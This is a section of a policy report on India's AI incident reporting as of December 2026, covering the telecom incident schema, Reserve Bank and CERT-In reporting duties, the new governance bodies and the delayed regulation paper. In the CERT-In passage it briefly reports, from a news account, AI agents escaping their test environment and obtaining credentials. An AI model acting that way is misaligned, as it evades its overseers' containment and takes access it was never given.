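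The case of Kosovo suggests that local collection could also find incidents the international press mostly ignores, an advantage Raju and Ravindran touch on when they propose collecting India-specific incidents. One editor searching for incidents in Kosovo found more than a dozen of this kind. A small team that read the Hindi, Tamil and Bengali press every day would probably find far more in India, and it could start without a new law.

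The Internet Governance Project is right about the catalogue and the format, and MeitY could import much of both. Its argument is less convincing as an objection to the whole project, since no foreign body is likely to search India's regional press systematically or persuade an Indian bank to describe its failures in confidence. McGregor proposes that governments begin with AI security incidents, where reporting is already established and faces less political opposition. That would be the quickest start for India, because CERT-In already receives cybersecurity reports, but it would leave out wrongly refused loans and most of the other everyday harms that the committee wanted to measure.

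### The systems side by side

| System | What counts | Who reports | Who runs it | What happens to a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Actual harm, plus plausible future harm as "hazards" | Nobody; software collects news | OECD | Models classify it and the OECD publishes it |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Anyone, voluntarily; editors also search | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Editors review, group and publish it |
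| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Providers, by law, within 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | Provider investigates; authority acts within seven days and notifies the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Frontier developers, by law, within 15 days or 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential review; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
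| India, November 2025 guidelines | Actual harm, though the glossary adds potential harm | Organisations, regulators and individuals, voluntarily | No named central body; regulators or others run local databases | Analysis for policymakers; no set procedure for individual cases |

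## What India has put in place by December 2026

A search in December 2026 found no live national database of AI incidents in India, though a ministry could have drafted a schema or picked a host without announcing it. The telecom department already has a finished format for recording incidents, a Reserve Bank committee has recommended that financial firms report them, and CERT-In receives legally required reports of cyberattacks. Each of these could grow into one of the local databases that the federated design needs.

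### The telecom standard

The telecom format began as research by Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene. Agarwal is an official at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's telecom department, and Nene is at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology. Their paper *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) mainly compares two public catalogues. In September 2024, the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents, and the AIAAIC Repository had 1,009 incidents plus 411 broader "issues".

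They found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database were hard to combine. By their count, the catalogues shared only five fields: an ID number, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Only AIAAIC had fields for a system's name, purpose and technology, and only the AI Incident Database had one for who was affected.

Their own schema has 30 fields. Four hold details about the person submitting the report and stay hidden from the public. Six of the other 26 appear in neither catalogue:

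- the version of the application
- severity
- cause
- harm to property
- psychological harm
- harm to human rights

In the pension example, the version number would have let an official see from the records, without asking the department, whether every failed face scan came from the same release of the app. But the schema has no field for what the organisation did about the failure, so the official could not look up whether anyone had fixed it.

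Agarwal and Nene also wanted stricter criteria for what belongs in a database. They objected to AIAAIC's entries on smog from gas turbines at a data centre run by the AI company xAI, and on industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, because no AI application had caused the harm. They doubted that a copyright lawsuit over training data met the OECD's definition of an incident. I think they read that definition too narrowly. It covers harm that the *development* of an AI system causes indirectly, including harm to the environment and breaches of intellectual property law. Agarwal later sat on the committee that drafted the November 2025 guidelines, which adopted the OECD's definition. A telecom database that followed their reading would leave out cases that the national one should include.

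The taxonomy sorts each incident in five ways. Suppose an AI system switches off mobile towers at night to save power, mistakes a festival for a quiet evening, and leaves a district without service for two hours. An operator might classify it like this:

| Question | Some of the options | The festival outage |
|---|---|---|
| What type of incident? | Network disruption, security breach, AI mismanagement | Network disruption |
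| Which system was affected? | Core network, edge or access network, cloud | Edge or access network |
| How severe? | Low, moderate, high, critical | Moderate, because the outage is regional |
| What caused it? | AI misconfiguration, security vulnerability, human error | AI misconfiguration |
| What harm followed? | Physical, psychological, reputational and others | Psychological, and perhaps reputational |

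Another operator could reasonably choose "AI mismanagement" as the type, since its listed examples are faulty AI decisions and incorrect allocation of resources. The list of types mixes events with their causes. Unless the instructions specify which type to choose, a count of network disruptions will depend partly on who filled in the form.

The severity levels have a different problem: their examples are all outages, from brief slowdowns to nationwide failures. If a phone company's fraud model wrongly disconnects 10,000 migrant workers, no level fits because the network is still working. Raju and Ravindran's scale has a similar gap, and the two scales don't convert into each other. An official who asked a central system for every "critical" incident would get power cuts and telecom outages, but nothing comparable from a hospital that used the IIT Madras scale.

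TEC turned the idea into a draft national standard in 2025. In June, Grover reported in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (2025) that it would cover AI system failures, unexpected results and harmful effects of automated decisions. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds that the government wanted a centralised database covering telecoms, power and energy, and that TEC planned to extend the standard to other sectors. Reports would give the application, cause, location, sector and severity, all of which are fields in Agarwal and Nene's schema. The draft prioritised learning from incidents over penalising those who report them, as both government texts do.

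The standard is now final. TEC, which is part of the telecom department, had released it by late December 2025, according to Bansal (2025). The government notified it under the Telecommunications Act as TEC 57090:2025 on 17 April 2026 (Government of India, 2026).

That notice gives the format official status but does not require anyone to report an incident. It sets no deadline or penalty and gives no address for sending reports. It is unclear whether any telecom operator keeps records in the format, or whether TEC has set up the centralised database described in 2025.

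The telecom department has also taken the idea to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecom standards. In September 2025 it submitted a *Proposal for a new work item* with a first draft of an international schema. The schema applies only to broadband cable networks, a narrower scope than the Indian standard's, but it covers more kinds of failure. The ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* mentions bias and poor accessibility as well as degraded service, and is meant to be compatible with the OECD's work on incident reporting. Agarwal is one of its three editors.

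The ITU listed the text as "under study" in January 2026, with July as the target date. On 20 June, the department submitted a *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) for a meeting that began on 6 July. It is unclear whether the ITU has approved the text since. Approved ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law.

### Banking

In August 2025 a Reserve Bank of India committee published a report on AI in finance, known as FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence). It recommended a tiered system for reporting AI incidents, with a tolerant approach to firms that disclose problems in good faith.

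Such a rule would address the worry that a bank gives its regulator evidence against itself when it reports an incident. The Reserve Bank is well placed to write one because it supervises the banks and decides how to treat their mistakes. A promise from MeitY would reassure a bank's lawyers less, since MeitY cannot bind the Reserve Bank.

It is not clear that the recommendation has become a rule. In July 2026 the Finance Ministry told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the Reserve Bank had issued the framework, according to TaxGuru's *Government Issues AI Governance Framework for Financial Sector* (2026). But the Reserve Bank can issue a committee's report without ordering banks to follow it, and a duty to report would normally come in a direction addressed to them. The ministry also listed credit underwriting among the sector's uses of AI, so the wrongly refused loan is more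 than a hypothetical risk. Until the Reserve Bank issues such a direction, a bank that finds this fault in its model probably has no specific duty to report it as an AI incident.

### What CERT-In's six-hour rule covers

CERT-In's reporting duty is much firmer. Its April 2022 directions require service providers, companies, data centres and government bodies to report listed cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. The list includes data breaches, unauthorised access, phishing and attacks on digital payment systems. It also covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activity affecting AI and machine learning systems.

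So the duty covers cases where a criminal corrupts the training data of a hospital's diagnostic model, or an outsider steals customer records through a bank's chatbot. It probably also covers some failures without a human attacker. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes AI agents that escaped their test environment and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents did this to an Indian company, "unauthorised access" would be a natural description, even if no person had told them to do it.

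Deepfakes are harder to fit into CERT-In's reporting rules. A company that received a phone call in its chief executive's cloned voice could report it as spoofing or phishing. If a call in the same voice persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings, she has no duty to report it to CERT-In, and it may be unclear which company does.

The duty does not cover harm that involves no attack or intrusion, such as the biased lending model's refusals and the pension app's failed face scans. The welfare department in the pension example would also fall outside the telecom standard and the Reserve Bank's remit, so none of the three existing measures would record its failure.

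CERT-In shows little sign of moving towards such cases. In July 2026 a junior minister gave parliament a long account of the agency's work on AI, reported in Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). CERT-In had run ten exercises on AI-driven attacks in June and July, for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, and in June had issued guidelines telling technology suppliers to use AI-assisted security testing. Nearly everything in the account concerned attackers who use AI or the security of AI systems, which is sensible work for a cybersecurity agency.

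### The new institutions

MeitY has created the two coordinating bodies that the guidelines proposed. Its *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), an order dated 13 April, sets up the proposed AI Governance Group as the AIGEG, with the IT minister as chair. *Tech Ticker* (2026), a news blog, reports that the Principal Scientific Adviser recommended in January that the adviser chair the group, but the order makes the adviser an ordinary member.

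The order gives the group nine tasks, and none of them mentions an incident database. The group could still take responsibility for one, because its tasks include "oversee national initiatives" on AI governance and studying emerging risks. Incident records would directly help with a third task, which is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The group must judge readiness by data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity of workers to adjust. The order does not mention a record of past harm, which seems at least as relevant to whether a hospital should deploy an AI system.

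The group's membership also matters because local databases depend on sectoral regulators. The head of the telecom department has a permanent seat, but the Reserve Bank, the health ministry and CERT-In do not, though the group can presumably invite them. These bodies would have to collect most of the incident reports if the group asked for them.

MeitY's top official chairs the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, whose members include Ravindran, another engineering professor and representatives of three industry associations, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026). Ravindran has now taken part in every stage of the proposal and is probably the database's best advocate inside the government. Nobody on the reported list represents consumers or people harmed by AI systems.

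Tech Observer wrote in April that the committee had not announced its first meetings. As of December, there was no known report of either body meeting, although government committees often meet without publicity.

India also has the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but Business Standard's September 2026 description of its work does not include collecting incidents. Some people in the industry want a much more powerful body. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing firm AiEnsured, told the newspaper that India needs an independent regulator that can "demand testing, investigate incidents, order fixes". Padmanabhuni's firm would gain from compulsory testing, but the point about investigations is still valid, because neither CERT-In nor the Safety Institute has a stated job of finding out why a pension app, for example, failed.

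### The delayed consultation paper

The government has meanwhile changed its position on a separate AI law, which it had rejected in the November guidelines. In April 2026 officials said they expected the new governance group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies operating in India (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). On 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

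A law could create a duty to report incidents and a body with the power to ask for evidence, neither of which the guidelines provided. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised that MeitY would publish a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He said it would cover safety, deepfakes and skills, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) adds psychological risks and says that technology companies must take much of the responsibility for preventing harm.

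Incident reporting is not among those topics, though "safety" could include it, and a minister's remarks at an event may not cover everything in a long document. Nobody outside the government can check yet. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

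The change of mind weakens the original case for the database, which was supposed to show whether and where India needed stricter rules. The government has decided without that evidence that India needs a law. This may well be the right decision, since a country can learn from disasters elsewhere without waiting for its own. But the database would now help mostly with the details of regulation, such as which uses to restrict and which rules have failed.

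The government may also have a quicker route than a new law. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of rules and drafts from July, includes a draft amendment to the IT rules that would require online intermediaries to follow MeitY's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines. Intermediaries are companies, such as social media platforms, that carry other people's content, and one that disobeyed could lose its legal protection from liability for that content. If the government adopts the draft, MeitY could perhaps require platforms to report AI incidents by issuing an advisory. This would work for deepfakes but not for a bank's lending model or a state's pension app, which don't involve a platform carrying someone else's content.

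### Progress against the action plan

In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, published a summary of the guidelines that left the action plan's stages for the database unchanged. These are the steps most relevant to the database, and how far each had got by December:

| Step | Stage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the governance group and expert committee | Short term | Done in April 2026 |
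| Develop a risk classification for India | Short term | The group must sort uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer"; unclear whether a wider classification exists |
| Prepare the groundwork for the database | Short term | Telecom format final; no national host or schema named in the February summary or the order creating the group |
| Prepare grievance mechanisms | Short term | The IT rules provide one for AI-generated content; unclear for other harms |
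| Review the law and suggest amendments | Short term | Minister favours a law; consultation paper delayed |
| Operate the national database | Medium term | No live database found |

Since the plan has no dates, none of these steps is formally late. The missing national schema is probably the most urgent, because sectors are going ahead without it. Telecoms already has an official format with its own severity levels, and the Reserve Bank could introduce another whenever it acts on its committee's advice. MeitY could avoid much of the work of reconciling these formats later by publishing even a short list of compulsory fields. This would not need a new law, a host or a working portal.
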